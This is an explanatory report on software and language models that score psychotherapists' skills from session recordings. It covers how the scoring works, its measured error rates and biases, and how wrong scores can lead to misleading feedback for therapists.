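# Human oversight of automated scoring of therapists' skills: errors, deference, deskilling and assistive use

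## How therapists' skills are scored, by people and by software

Automated scoring of psychotherapy uses software to rate how skilfully a therapist worked in a recorded session. The software transcribes the speech, rates the text on a scale that clinicians already use, and returns scores, often with written advice. It assesses human therapists, not chatbots that deliver therapy. It mostly measures fidelity, meaning how closely and competently a therapist delivers a treatment as its designers intended. Most of the work concerns motivational interviewing (MI) and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). MI, common in addiction services, is a counselling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. CBT is a structured therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. The scores can be wrong and can affect a therapist's training or job, so it matters how clinicians use them and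 whether they would notice an error.

### Why sessions are scored, and why so few are

Therapists in training often record sessions and review them with a supervisor, the senior clinician responsible for their work. This mostly stops once they qualify. In the University of Washington's *AI software created to help psychotherapists enhance skills*, David Atkins, a psychologist who helped build one of the main scoring systems, argues that therapists still need feedback after training. He wants them to keep practising, as professional musicians do with scales.

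Therapists' skills seem to need upkeep. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* (Creed, Salama and colleagues, 2022) describes a Philadelphia programme that trains community therapists in CBT. The share of therapists who showed competence on a standard scale rose from 2% before training to 79.6% by the end. But the average final score was 41.2 against a pass mark of 40, so even a small decline would take the average below the pass mark, and research cited in the paper suggests that gains wear off without further feedback.

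Clinics also score sessions to show funders that they deliver the treatment they are paid for, and researchers do it to check that a trial tested the intended therapy. In a trial of CBT for delusions, *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, the researchers randomly selected one in five recorded sessions for five trained raters to score. Most recorded sessions therefore went unrated, even though this is careful practice by the standards of the field.

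The obstacle to scoring therapists' skills by hand is the labour involved. Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies*, report that an MI coder needs about three months of training and then up to two hours to code twenty minutes of conversation. *Rate My Therapist*, a study of automated empathy ratings, gives a figure of 85 minutes for the same task, including training time. Rating one CBT session often takes longer than the session itself, according to Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*. Even with the shortened CBT scale in *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, raters had to allow about 20 minutes for each 15-minute sample.

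In Philadelphia, each expert rating costs roughly $100 to $125, which is more than the clinic receives for the session itself. Creed and colleagues conservatively estimate that the city's public network delivers 4.5 million sessions a year. Rating them all at $100 each would cost $450 million, while the system's total annual spending is about $1 billion.

Supervisors work largely from what therapists tell them. Dorsey, Pullmann and colleagues (2018), in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference* of the Society for Implementation Research Collaboration, report on 28 supervisors in children's public mental health services who recorded their supervision meetings for a year. The supervisors gathered information from the therapist in 97% of the meetings and reviewed actual practice in 5%. Scoring software is supposed to fill this gap, but the gap also makes oversight harder, because a supervisor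 who rarely hears sessions has little to check a score against.

### The rating scales

Behavioural coding means labelling what a therapist says by type. For MI, Flemotomos and colleagues used the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, which has 19 labels for a therapist's utterances, plus one for speech too unclear to code. An utterance is one complete thought, which may be shorter or longer than a sentence. Coders also rate the whole session from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy and support for the client's autonomy.

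In an invented exchange, a client says he knows he should cut down on drinking, but nothing else gets him to sleep. The therapist makes a remark and asks a question. The client answers that he tried herbal tea and lay awake until three, and the therapist asks another question and offers a suggestion. A coder might mark the therapist's statements and questions like this.

| Therapist's words | Code | Reason |
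|---|---|---|
| "You want to drink less, and you dread the nights." | Complex reflection | Adds a feeling the client had not named |
| "What have you tried on the nights you didn't drink?" | Open question | Invites a free answer |
| "Did you drink last night?" | Closed question | Needs only yes or no |
| "I'd recommend pouring away whatever is in the house." | Advice without permission | The therapist did not ask first |

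The therapist offered one reflection for every two questions, half of the questions were open, and the therapist departed from motivational interviewing (MI) once, by giving advice. The same advice would have counted as good MI if the therapist had first asked whether a suggestion would be welcome.

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), the usual measure for CBT, is scored on the whole session. Raters give a mark from 0 to 6 on each of 11 items: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, pacing, guided discovery, focus on key thoughts and behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework. A total of 40 out of 66 conventionally counts as competent, which is an average of just over 3.6 per item. A research protocol, *Behavioral Nudges to Enhance Fidelity in Telehealth Sessions (BENEFITS)*, sets the threshold for a single item at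 4, so a therapist can pass overall while falling short on several skills.

Keywords are a poor guide to these scores. *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes a therapist who asked outright what the day's agenda was but scored low on agenda because they didn't follow it afterwards. In another low-scoring session, the word "homework" referred to children's schoolwork.

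The Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis (CTS-Psy) has 60 items, six in each of ten categories. Most are quite concrete, such as whether the therapist explained the reason for an intervention or asked if the client foresaw any problem with the homework. Raters enter 1 if the therapist did the thing appropriately, 0 if the therapist wrongly left it out, and 9 if leaving it out was right, which then counts as a 1. The 9 makes the scale harder to apply than it looks, because raters must know enough about therapy to recognize when an omission was right. For example, a therapist who drops the homework review because the client has arrived in crisis may lose no points.

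Trained coders do not always agree when they score therapists' skills. When several coders marked the same motivational interviewing (MI) sessions for Flemotomos and colleagues, their counts of open questions matched almost perfectly (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was only 0.12 for affirmations, which are remarks that credit the client with something. Any program that aims to reproduce expert ratings therefore has a less reliable standard to match for some skills than for others.

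### From recording to report

The best-documented scoring system is CORE-MI. Researchers at several American universities built it in the 2010s and ran it in a university counselling centre from September 2017 to March 2020. Two microphones hung from the ceiling of each office. Once the client and therapist had consented, the therapist pressed record and the audio went straight to the software.

The program first separates speech from silence and noise. It then works out who spoke when, a step called diarization. To do this, it cuts the speech into short pieces, computes a numerical voice profile for each, and groups similar pieces until two groups remain, on the assumption that two people are in the room. Speech recognition turns the pieces into words. To identify the therapist, the program compares each speaker's words with two statistical language models, one fitted to therapists' speech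 and the other to clients', and assigns the roles by the better match. Finally, it divides the speakers' turns into utterances.

A neural network then gives each of the therapist's utterances one of nine labels. The developers merged the original 19 codes into these nine because human coders hardly ever used some of them and others were very close in meaning. A separate model estimates the six whole-session marks from the words and short phrases in the transcript. The software uses these results to calculate summary figures: the ratio of reflections to questions, the percentage of questions that were open, each person's share of the talking, and an overall fidelity score out of 12. The 12 points come from six measures, each worth one point for reaching a basic benchmark and two for an advanced one.

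The therapist gets all this as an interactive web page, which users in an earlier study found easy to follow. The page shows the session as a coloured timeline, and moving the cursor over a turn displays its words and their code. It also includes the full transcript and the recording, so a therapist who doubts a label can check it by finding the sentence and listening to it.

Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. If the software groups the voices wrongly, for instance because two people sound alike, it may score the client's words as the therapist's. Flemotomos and colleagues therefore made the program stop and show an error message if the recording lasts under a minute or over five hours, if less than a quarter of it is speech, if the average stretch of speech runs beyond 20 seconds, or if one person does less than a tenth of the talking. Of 5,097 recordings, 4,268 passed. Some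 of the rest were not therapy but recordings started by accident. These checks cover only the sound and the separation of speakers, so they don't catch a garbled transcript or a wrong label, although the developers planned to add such checks.

### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

CORE-MI is built from classifiers, programs that developers fit to examples people have already coded. Developers need many such examples. The network that labels utterances was trained on hundreds of hand-coded MI sessions from clinical trials, then on 50 more from the counselling centre. The CBT classifier that Flemotomos and colleagues described in the same year used more than a thousand sessions, rated by 28 doctoral-level experts.

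Five of the CORE-MI researchers, including Atkins, founded a company called Lyssn to sell the technology. They hold equity in it and also wrote some of the main studies of these systems, so they have a financial interest in the findings. Lyssn began with MI and moved on to CBT, using 2,494 rated recordings from the Philadelphia programme to build a model for each of the 11 CTRS items. Creed and colleagues, several of whom founded or work for the company, report that Lyssn also employs its own human coders and uses their ratings to check the software on an ongoing basis.

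With large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, researchers can instead put the rating scale into the instructions and ask for scores. Pillai and colleagues did this with the CTS-Psy, using recordings of CBT with people who had schizophrenia and related conditions. They transcribed the sessions by machine, removed identifying details, and gave the text to three freely available models running on their own computers. They prompted each model to act as an expert clinical supervisor, explained what scores of 0 and 1 mean, and listed the items.

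Much of their study compares ways of prompting the model. They tried all 60 items at once, then smaller batches, down to one category of six at a time. In one version, the model gives a score and then justifies it. In another, it copies out one or two relevant passages, assesses them against the item, and then gives a score. This order is meant to stop the model from making up a justification for a score it has already chosen. In a further version, a second model criticises the ratings and the first one revises them. The team settled on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, working through one category at a time and copying out the evidence before scoring.

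To write the feedback, the program picks the three lowest-scoring of the five categories that deal with specific CBT techniques. It passes the scores, quotations and assessments for those 18 items back to the language model. The model then writes one sentence of praise and, for each of the three categories, two or three sentences suggesting what to do differently next time.

A classifier needs many expert ratings for each new scale and mostly returns a label or a number. A language model can apply a new scale as soon as somebody has written the prompt, and it gives quotations and reasons with its scores that a supervisor can read. Pillai and colleagues still needed experts to check how good the scores were, so two supervisors rated 30 sessions, making 1,800 separate judgements. This check is easy to leave out, because anyone with a rating scale and a language model can now produce plausible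 scores, with reasons, without it.

In these versions, both methods score only text. One CTS-Psy item covers whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, which a transcript cannot show. Pillai and colleagues kept no recordings, to protect privacy, so a reviewer could not check the score on that item against the audio.

### Measuring agreement with experts

A *false flag* occurs when the software marks a skill as missing or poor but expert raters would accept it. A *missed problem* occurs when the software passes something that experts would mark down. For example, the passing line on the CTRS is 40, so if the software gives a session a total of 37 and experts give it 43, the software has raised a false flag on the whole session.

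Counting correct answers is a bad way to summarize such errors, because in many sessions most items are met. Suppose experts rate a session on the CTS-Psy and find that it meets 50 of the 60 items, and three programs then score the same session.

| Program | False flags | Missed problems | Plain agreement | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 50 | 4 of 10 | 85% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
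| B | 20 of 50 | 1 of 10 | 65% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| C (marks everything as met) | 0 of 50 | 10 of 10 | 83% | 0.50 | 0 |

Program C is useless, even though its labels match the experts' 83% of the time. Balanced accuracy makes this visible by averaging the share of met items and the share of unmet items that a program labels correctly. Program A scores 0.75, the average of 45/50 and 6/10. Program C scores 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, which is what coin-tossing would achieve.

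Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement in another way. The experts mark 50 of the 60 items as met and program A marks 49, so they would agree on about 71% of items by chance if their choices were unrelated. They agree on 85%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

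A therapist cannot tell from either figure what a report will be like to read. Programs A and B have the same balanced accuracy, but B's report on a single session contains 20 unjustified criticisms, while A's contains five out of 11 criticisms in total. For comparison, the configuration that Pillai and colleagues chose reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.46, while their two human supervisors reached a kappa of 0.71 with each other.

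Vendors may use a different measure. Lyssn advertises that its software matches 90.7% of human performance in evaluating CBT. In the Philadelphia protocol, Creed and colleagues explain that the company's developers at the time calculated such percentages by dividing the correlation between software and human scores by the reliability of the human scores. With a correlation of 0.75 and a human reliability of 0.80, the software reaches 94% of human reliability. If Lyssn calculated the advertised figure this way, it does not mean that nine in ten scores are right, and it does not show the balance between false flags and missed problems.

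### Who sees the scores

The makers of CORE-MI designed its report for therapists working alone and for supervisors. Therapists, including trainees, can use it to see how they talk in sessions and choose something to practise. Supervisors can use it to choose which sessions to open and which passages to play, and to comment on particular moments. Creed and colleagues planned a trial of Lyssn's CBT scores in Philadelphia in which therapists and supervisors look at the reports together, and therapists may also log in by themselves. In these arrangements, a doubtful score is seen by someone who was in the session or can play the recording.

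Lyssn offers employers reports by session, team member, group or whole organisation, with an overview that shows who is doing well and who "could use additional support". A manager can use these to direct training, or to show a funder that staff deliver the treatment as agreed. They could also feed into an appraisal, where the manager would mostly not see the individual sentences behind a score. Pillai and colleagues rule out this use of their own system unless a person has reviewed the scores first. They say the software should make no decision by itself about a clinician's competence or employment, or about a patient's care. Their advice does not bind anyone else.

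Of the systems described here, only Lyssn's has a large base of working therapists in 2026. On the page for its *quality improvement* product, the company reports more than 75 measures, 4.3 million analysed sessions and over 100 client organisations. It also markets the software to health systems and insurers. Most of the language-model tools are still in research. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) is a training environment with simulated patients, trainees and experts, in which a language model acting as mentor rates whole transcripts on the CTRS. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, from August 2026, uses models as the student, patient and evaluator, and presents the results as groundwork needed before scoring real learners. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues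 (2026) rated therapists' behaviour across 1,573 sessions to study how therapy works rather than to grade anyone. Pillai and colleagues used real sessions and real therapists, and had three mental health experts judge the written feedback, but did not test what therapists would do with it.

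## How often the software is wrong, and about what

The error rate of scoring software depends on the model, the prompt, the skill and the recording. The fullest recent figures for real sessions come from Pillai and colleagues. Between them, two supervisors rated 30 of the 318 usable recordings from a trial in which 45 people with psychosis had CBT with master's-level therapists. Both supervisors rated ten of the 30, and their agreement on those ten was a kappa of 0.71.

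### Agreement with expert supervisors

The team tried three freely available models, five ways of dividing up the 60 items and three ways of asking for a judgement, for a total of 45 combinations. The results varied widely. Gemma4-26B, the largest of the three models, had a kappa of 0.09 in one set-up and 0.50 in another, on the same transcripts. A supervisor who knows only that a language model scored a session therefore knows very little about how good the scores are. Somebody has to check that particular model with that particular prompt.

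The set-up Pillai and colleagues chose, which used the small model Qwen3.5-9B, had the highest balanced accuracy (0.72) but a lower kappa than Gemma (0.46 against 0.50). They preferred Qwen because of bias, which here means the gap between the share of items a program marks as met and the share experts would mark as met. They estimated this gap from the 30 rated sessions and used it to correct the scores of the 288 unrated ones.

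Qwen's bias was about one percentage point. Both Gemma models were too generous in every set-up. The larger one overstated the share of items met by 24 to 28 points when it gave a score first and justified it afterwards, by about 15 when it collected evidence first, and by 8 to 12 when a second model criticised its ratings. With a 28-point bias, it would pass about 17 more items than experts would in a 60-item session. A program like that raises few false flags but misses many problems, and therapists are unlikely to complain about it.

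The figures for the chosen set-up are probably slightly too high. It scored best of the 45 set-ups tried on the same 30 sessions that its figures come from, and the best of many attempts usually scores well partly through luck. When the team ran it three times, balanced accuracy was 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. About 90% of the labels stayed the same, so roughly six of the 60 items in a session could change if someone ran the program again.

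### Right on average, wrong on the items

A bias near zero means only that false flags and missed problems roughly balance out. The expected number of each can be worked out with some arithmetic.

Let p be the share of items that are truly unmet, u the share of unmet items that the program flags, and m the share of met items that it passes. Let J = u + m − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. J is 0 for coin-tossing and 1 for a perfect program.

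If the average bias is zero, the program flags exactly as many items as are truly unmet. The share of flags that are right is then the same as u. The false flags must also equal the missed problems in number, so (1 − p)(1 − m) = p(1 − u). Using this to remove m from the formula for J, and solving for u, gives:

share of flags that are right = J + (1 − J)p

A balanced accuracy of 0.72 gives a J of 0.44. Pillai and colleagues don't report the true share of unmet items, but if it is 20% and the program flags the same share, only 55% of the flags are right (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.55). In a 60-item session, 12 items would be unmet and the program would flag 12. More than five of those flags would be false and the program would miss more than five unmet items, yet the therapist's total score would be exactly right because the two kinds of error cancel out.

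| True share of unmet items | Unmet items out of 60 | Flags | Right flags | False flags | Missed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 12 | 12 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 24 | 24 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The better the therapist, the less a flag is worth. For someone who meets 90% of the items, half of the criticisms are wrong.

The calculation assumes zero bias, and the real figures come close to that. With zero bias, kappa equals J for any p, so it should be 0.44, and the measured value was 0.46. As a rough comparison with people, the same formula implies that if two supervisors with a kappa of 0.71 each flag 12 items in a session, they agree on about nine of them and differ on about three.

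The software's accuracy also varies by skill. Balanced accuracy was 0.87 for social skills training, 0.71 for homework and 0.68 for agenda setting, but 0.55 for guided discovery, 0.54 for feedback and 0.53 for collaboration. Chance would give 0.50. On a related measure, where chance is zero, the margin of error included zero for six of the ten categories. One reason is that each category has only 180 expert judgements, and the experts found few faults in some categories. Still, guided discovery is central to CBT, and it is one of the five categories from which the program picks its advice to therapists.

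### A test on a second trial

Pillai and colleagues then ran the chosen set-up on 102 sessions from a separate trial, then still under way, in which 13 people received CBT and nine received supportive contact. The same therapist delivered both, so differences between therapists could not explain a difference in scores. The CBT sessions scored higher on all five categories of specific technique, and the difference was statistically significant for all but guided discovery.

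No expert had rated these sessions, so the test cannot show how many labels were right. It is also fairly easy to pass, because CBT sessions contain homework, thought records and role plays that supportive contact mostly lacks. Supervisors need the program to tell a good CBT session from a mediocre one, which is harder, and a program could pass this test without being able to do that.

Another check used the therapy manual, which schedules social skills training for weeks 7 and 8. The average score for this category was 1.30 out of 6 in weeks 1 to 6 and about 3.22 in weeks 7 and 8, so the software clearly detected when the training took place. But the low early scores are odd, because the CTS-Psy gives full credit for rightly leaving something out. A therapist who follows the manual is right to leave out social skills training in week 3, so their score should be close to 6.

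The software seems to have scored whether the training happened, but the scale is meant to measure whether the therapist acted appropriately. The supervisors may have read the items this way too, since their scores agreed with the software's better in this category than in any other. Either way, a low score for social skills training in week 3 is not evidence of poor therapy.

### Larger and newer models

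Pillai and colleagues note that large proprietary models might give different results from the three models they tested. Other studies from 2026 used proprietary models, but with different scales.

Chen and colleagues compared how well six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, label what therapists say. They measured agreement between the models and human raters using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical ratings and is 1 when raters agree perfectly. For empathy, the ICC ranged from 0.70 with GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six, to 0.84 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For reflections, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.79, compared with 0.65 among the human raters themselves. The newer models did better than GPT-4o-mini, but the most powerful were not always the best. The lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored slightly higher overall than Claude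 Opus 4.8.

These results are good, but the task was easier because professional transcribers had prepared the text. Each empathy measure was based on 50 remarks. The human raters were students with some training in psychology, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading the figures as agreement with expert clinicians. The researchers ran five of the models in June 2026, so later models have not been tested on this task.

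The results were much worse in Kenya, where young adults without professional qualifications lead group sessions on mental health in secondary schools. In *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*, Lilan, Mochama and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 52 real sessions on six seven-point scales. Two supervisors who did not know its scores rated the same sessions. The ICC between the software and the supervisors' average ranged from −0.06 to 0.20, which is close to no agreement. Three runs of the software on the same sessions agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.44 to 0.74 depending on the scale.

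At the other extreme, *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* reports ICCs of 0.93 and 0.96 between a smaller Gemini model and a panel of people. Part of the gap arises because the ICC compares the disagreement between raters with the differences between sessions. The Kenyan supervisors gave nearly every session about 6 out of 7, so there were few differences to agree about. The Gemini study used simulated sessions in which language models were told to play novice, intermediate and expert therapists, so the sessions differed greatly and almost anyone could have ranked them. Thirteen of the study's 16 human raters were members of the public recruited online.

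The same simulation study sorted 133 transcripts from AnnoMI, a public collection of counselling sessions, into high and low quality with 91.7% accuracy. This is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every session high would be right 83% of the time. *TherapyGym* (2026), a study of chatbot therapists by Huang and colleagues, used the same transcripts and reports that 110 are labelled "high" and 23 "low".

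Lilan and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that works better when scores are close together. On three of the six scales, the software's agreement with the human raters was 0.69 to 0.76, higher than the raters' agreement with each other, which was 0.42 to 0.60. The researchers interpreted this as substantial agreement. But a program that gave every session a 6 would also do well on AC2, because most of the human scores were close to 6. The Kenyan results therefore do not show whether the software can tell a strong session from a weak one.

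### Where the errors come from

Errors begin with the transcript. The Kenyan groups mix English, Kiswahili and Sheng, a slang common among young people. After the researchers trained speech recognition software on eight hours of such speech, it still made about one error for every three words (a word error rate of 0.34), though most of the meaning survived. Other researchers report higher error rates, from 0.51 to 0.60, for the software without this training on Swahili read aloud.

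Lilan and colleagues found the largest discrepancy in scores for required content, where the supervisors gave an average of 6.1 out of 7 and the software gave 3.2. The two differed by more than one point in 94% of sessions. A group leader may cover a required point in a few words, and Lilan and colleagues suspect that recognition errors destroyed many of these short phrases, which may help explain the discrepancy.

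Typed conversations avoid the problem because they have no speech to transcribe or tone of voice to lose. Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, trained a classifier on chats from a Dutch suicide prevention helpline. It reached a kappa of 0.69 for counsellors' behaviour. The comparison with spoken therapy is only rough, since the coding scheme was different and the classifier learned from thousands of labelled messages.

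Even a perfect transcript leaves out how people sound. Pillai and colleagues think this may explain part of the gap between their software's scores and the supervisors'. When preparing the text for the model, they also deleted "um", "uh" and similar sounds, along with short replies by the therapist such as "okay" and "yeah". This removed much of the evidence for two CTS-Psy items, one on whether the therapist spoke without frequent hesitations and the other on the balance of listening and talking.

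The Kenyan team tried to keep some of this information by giving the model measurements of pitch, pauses and turn-taking along with the words. They did not test whether this improved the scores.

Software also lacks context that a supervisor would have. It may have no record of which week of treatment it is scoring, as with the social skills training. Removing names and places to protect clients can also remove details that matter to a judgement. In Kenya, supervisors gave credit when a leader made a required point in their own words or local slang, but the software seems to have applied the rules more literally and marked leaders down for missing scripted phrases.

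Some skills are hard to score because they are rare or subtle. In older studies that Pellemans and colleagues summarise, programs did well on common, concrete behaviour such as asking questions, but worse on remarks that emphasise the client's autonomy and, in some studies, on affirmations. Pellemans and colleagues left two codes out of their own study because counsellors so seldom showed the behaviour. Few of the older teams had tested their programs on data held back from training, so even the good results are hard to trust. Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and found that almost half did not include a description of how the researchers had prepared their data.

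Language models need no training examples, but they also do worse on skills that take more interpretation to recognise. Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, had GPT-4.1 code 72 messages from two practice sessions in Spanish with a simulated teenager. Kappa was 0.91 for giving information, about 0.7 for open questions and 0.00 for complex reflections. Two sessions contain few complex reflections, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the low agreement fits the other evidence.

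Software can also score the outward signs of a skill rather than the skill itself. In Kenya, it gave higher marks than the supervisors did for facilitation skill and lower marks for thoroughness. Lilan and colleagues suggest that it rewarded open questions and reflective phrases without judging whether they came at the right moment or left students time to think. A leader who hurried through a session using the right phrases would still get a high mark for facilitation.

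A study of cultural skills gives the clearest example of the difference between what therapists talk about and how they talk about it. Goldberg, Tanana and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Assessment of Multicultural Orientation through Machine Learning*, showed 100 students seven short videos of actors playing clients. Each client raised an issue of culture or identity, such as being the only Black man in an office. The students, most of them training as counsellors or psychologists, replied to the camera as if they were the therapist. Trained coders rated the replies, and the researchers fitted a classifier to the transcripts.

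| Quality rated | What it means | Correlation with coders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural opportunity | Takes up the chance to discuss culture | 0.81 |
| Cultural humility | Is respectful and curious, and doesn't act superior | 0.46 |
| Cultural comfort | Is at ease in the conversation | 0.41 |

A mention of culture is visible in a person's words, but ease shows largely in the voice and face, which the classifier did not have. Goldberg and colleagues cite 0.70 as the minimum that researchers usually recommend for clinical use. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the coders' ratings. The participants were students answering videos, not therapists in sessions, and the classifier belongs to an older generation than the language models of 2026. Four of the eight authors have a financial stake in Lyssn.

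Some apparent errors come from the people who supply the labels. In the Kenyan study, the same software scores for whether a session covered its prescribed topic had an agreement of 0.76 with one supervisor and 0.44 with the other. Among the four aspects of empathy that Chen and colleagues measured, GPT-4o-mini agreed least with people on emotional reactions and reflections, where the raters also agreed least with each other.

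Disagreement among human raters also limits how accurate a developer can make the software or show it to be. *TherapyGym* cites a reliability of 0.59 for human raters in the original study of the CTRS. Under the method Lyssn's developers have used, a correlation of 0.59 with human scores on that scale would count as 100% of human performance.

### Whether some groups get more errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between therapists. If software mislabels 10% of items for nine therapists and 40% for a tenth, the average is only 13%. A correction for overall bias would not help the tenth therapist.

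There are good reasons to expect such differences. Speech recognition that works poorly for an accent or dialect will give the scoring program a worse transcript. A model that looks for standard phrases may give a lower score to a therapist who makes the same point in local idiom. Chen and colleagues warn that models may misclassify emotional restraint that is normal in a client's culture as disengagement. They could not test this because their data were anonymous and came from only 37 clients.

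There is little direct evidence on whether the software's errors differ between groups of people. Lilan and colleagues compared its errors by the leaders' sex and age and found no significant differences, but only 13 of the 52 sessions had a male leader. Judging by how much the errors varied, the study could reliably detect a gap between men and women only if it was around one point or more on the seven-point scale. The researchers say their check could rule out only large effects. They did not check for differences by accent, dialect or ethnicity. Pillai and colleagues used data from a trial in which 52% of the clients were not white, but they did not break down errors by group.

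The study of cultural skills did not test whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. But if software recognises cultural humility poorly, therapists who are good at it get little credit, and clients from minorities may benefit most from that skill. The labels also reflect the coders' ideas of what is respectful. Seven of the nine coders were white, as were about 80% of the students they rated.

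### Comparison with human raters

Human raters make mistakes too. In the study by Cardozo and colleagues, two certified facilitators filled in a 21-item checklist for each session and reached a kappa of only 0.53 with each other. The software reached 0.67 with one of them, but agreement among all three was just 0.49, so its agreement with the other must have been much lower. When software and a single expert disagree, the expert is sometimes wrong. Supervisors also rarely review recordings, and most therapists never get a human rating at all, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect software score is often no score.

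How far this excuses the software's errors depends on how it is used. An unbiased program can give a fair picture of a whole service, because false flags and missed problems cancel out over many sessions. A clinic could reasonably use one to see whether a training course had raised its average score, provided that any bias stays the same over time. The excuse is much weaker for single items. On the earlier assumptions, a second supervisor would dispute about three of 12 flags, while the software would get more than five wrong, with the errors concentrated in skills such as guided discovery and collaboration.

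Human errors also vary from rater to rater, so a second opinion can correct them, but a program makes many of the same errors about everyone it scores. The Kenyan software gave low scores for required content in almost every session, so any manager who relied on it would have concluded that the whole workforce was leaving that content out. Running the program again is a poor substitute for a second rater, because in the set-up that Pillai and colleagues chose, about nine labels in ten stay the same, including most of the wrong ones.

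## How a wrong score becomes bad advice

Therapists act more on the advice that comes with a score than on the score itself. In Pillai and colleagues' system, a language model writes this advice using only the scores, quotations and assessments for the three lowest-scoring categories of technique. The model is not given the session, so it cannot find evidence that the scoring step overlooked.

The instructions for wording the advice also make errors harder to spot. The model has to name the specific moment or skill that the therapist missed, avoid repeating the item's wording, and sound like a peer supervisor. It isn't told how reliable each score is, so advice on guided discovery, where the scores are close to chance, sounds as confident as advice on homework. If the scoring step found no relevant passage, the therapist gets an unsupported claim that something did not happen, and might have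 to go through the whole session to disprove it.

### From false flag or missed problem to advice

One CTS-Psy item covers whether the therapist used questions to consider alternative explanations. In an invented example, a client with psychosis believes that his neighbours whisper about him at night. The therapist says, "I wonder what else a person might hear through a wall like that." After a pause, the client mentions the pipes. An expert would count this as meeting the item, but the software finds no question and marks the item as unmet. The report then suggests asking the client directly for other explanations. A therapist who follows this advice drops a gentle approach that was working and uses a blunter one, which may make the client feel disbelieved.

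Pillai and colleagues warn that wrong ratings could discourage effective practice in this way, especially with people who have serious mental illness. This is a prediction, since their study did not follow any therapist who used the feedback.

A missed problem can do harm by reassuring the therapist. Suppose a client who avoids people agrees to phone his sister before the next session. "That should be fine, shouldn't it?" says the therapist, and the client says yes. The software counts this as asking whether the client foresaw any problems with the homework. An expert would not, because the wording invites only agreement. The homework category scores well, so the report leaves homework out. When the client comes back without having phoned, the therapist has no hint that the question was at fault and may blame the client's motivation.

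The software gives no advice on some weaknesses, even when it scores them correctly. The five categories outside CBT technique (agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration) make up half of the scale but never lead to a suggestion. A therapist who ridiculed a client could lose marks for interpersonal effectiveness and still receive three tips on technique.

### Three criticisms for everyone

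Every report contains three suggestions, however good the session was. Even if a therapist met all 30 technique items and the software scored them all correctly, the program would still have to pick three categories and suggest what to do differently in each. The instructions do not let the model answer that a category needs no work.

Picking the lowest scores also tends to pick out errors. Suppose a therapist is equally good at all five categories and meets exactly five of the six items in each. Suppose the software has no overall bias, a balanced accuracy of 0.72, and independent errors. The formula in the previous section then implies that it catches 53% of unmet items and wrongly flags 9% of met items. It would give all five categories the same score in only about 3% of sessions, and in the rest it would report differences between the therapist's skills that do not exist.

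| Flags in a category | How often this happens | Share of those flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 1 | 47% | 31% |
| 2 | 20% | 58% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 70% |

Each category contains only one real fault, so if a category has two or more flags, at least one is false. The program looks for the categories with the most flags, which are those where false flags have accumulated. The software's errors in practice are probably not independent, because it scores all six items of a category together, and this would concentrate false flags even more.

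The same effect occurs in a weaker form when a therapist's skills really differ. It can also make bad advice look successful, because scores that were low partly through bad luck will usually be higher next time, whatever the therapist does. The therapist and supervisor may then credit the advice for the improvement.

Averaging several sessions before giving advice would reduce these random errors, but not errors that recur every week. For example, social skills training averages 1.30 out of 6 in the weeks before the manual schedules any. With an average that low, it must nearly always be among the three lowest of the five categories. Therapists would therefore keep getting advice to do more role play, and those who followed it would depart from the manual, reducing the fidelity that the feedback was meant to improve.

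### What the experts rated

Pillai and colleagues asked two therapists and a clinical psychologist, all familiar with CBT and serious mental illness, to rate 30 pieces of feedback on a scale of 1 to 5. Half came from the basic program and half from a version that also looked up passages in the therapy manual. Both versions averaged 4.62 for actionability. The basic program averaged 4.31 for clarity and 4.20 for usefulness, and the version with the manual averaged 4.40 for both.

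The experts also compared 30 pairs of feedback, each with one piece from each version for the same session. Their average kappa was 0.15 on which was more actionable and −0.02 on which was clearer, so their agreement on clarity was about what chance would predict. Near-identical pairs cannot explain most of this low agreement, because the researchers drew only five pairs from the third of sessions where the two versions were most alike and 15 from the third where they differed most. Pillai and colleagues conclude that both versions are good enough to make a choice difficult. That may be so, but the low agreement also means that the experts could not reliably tell which feedback was better.

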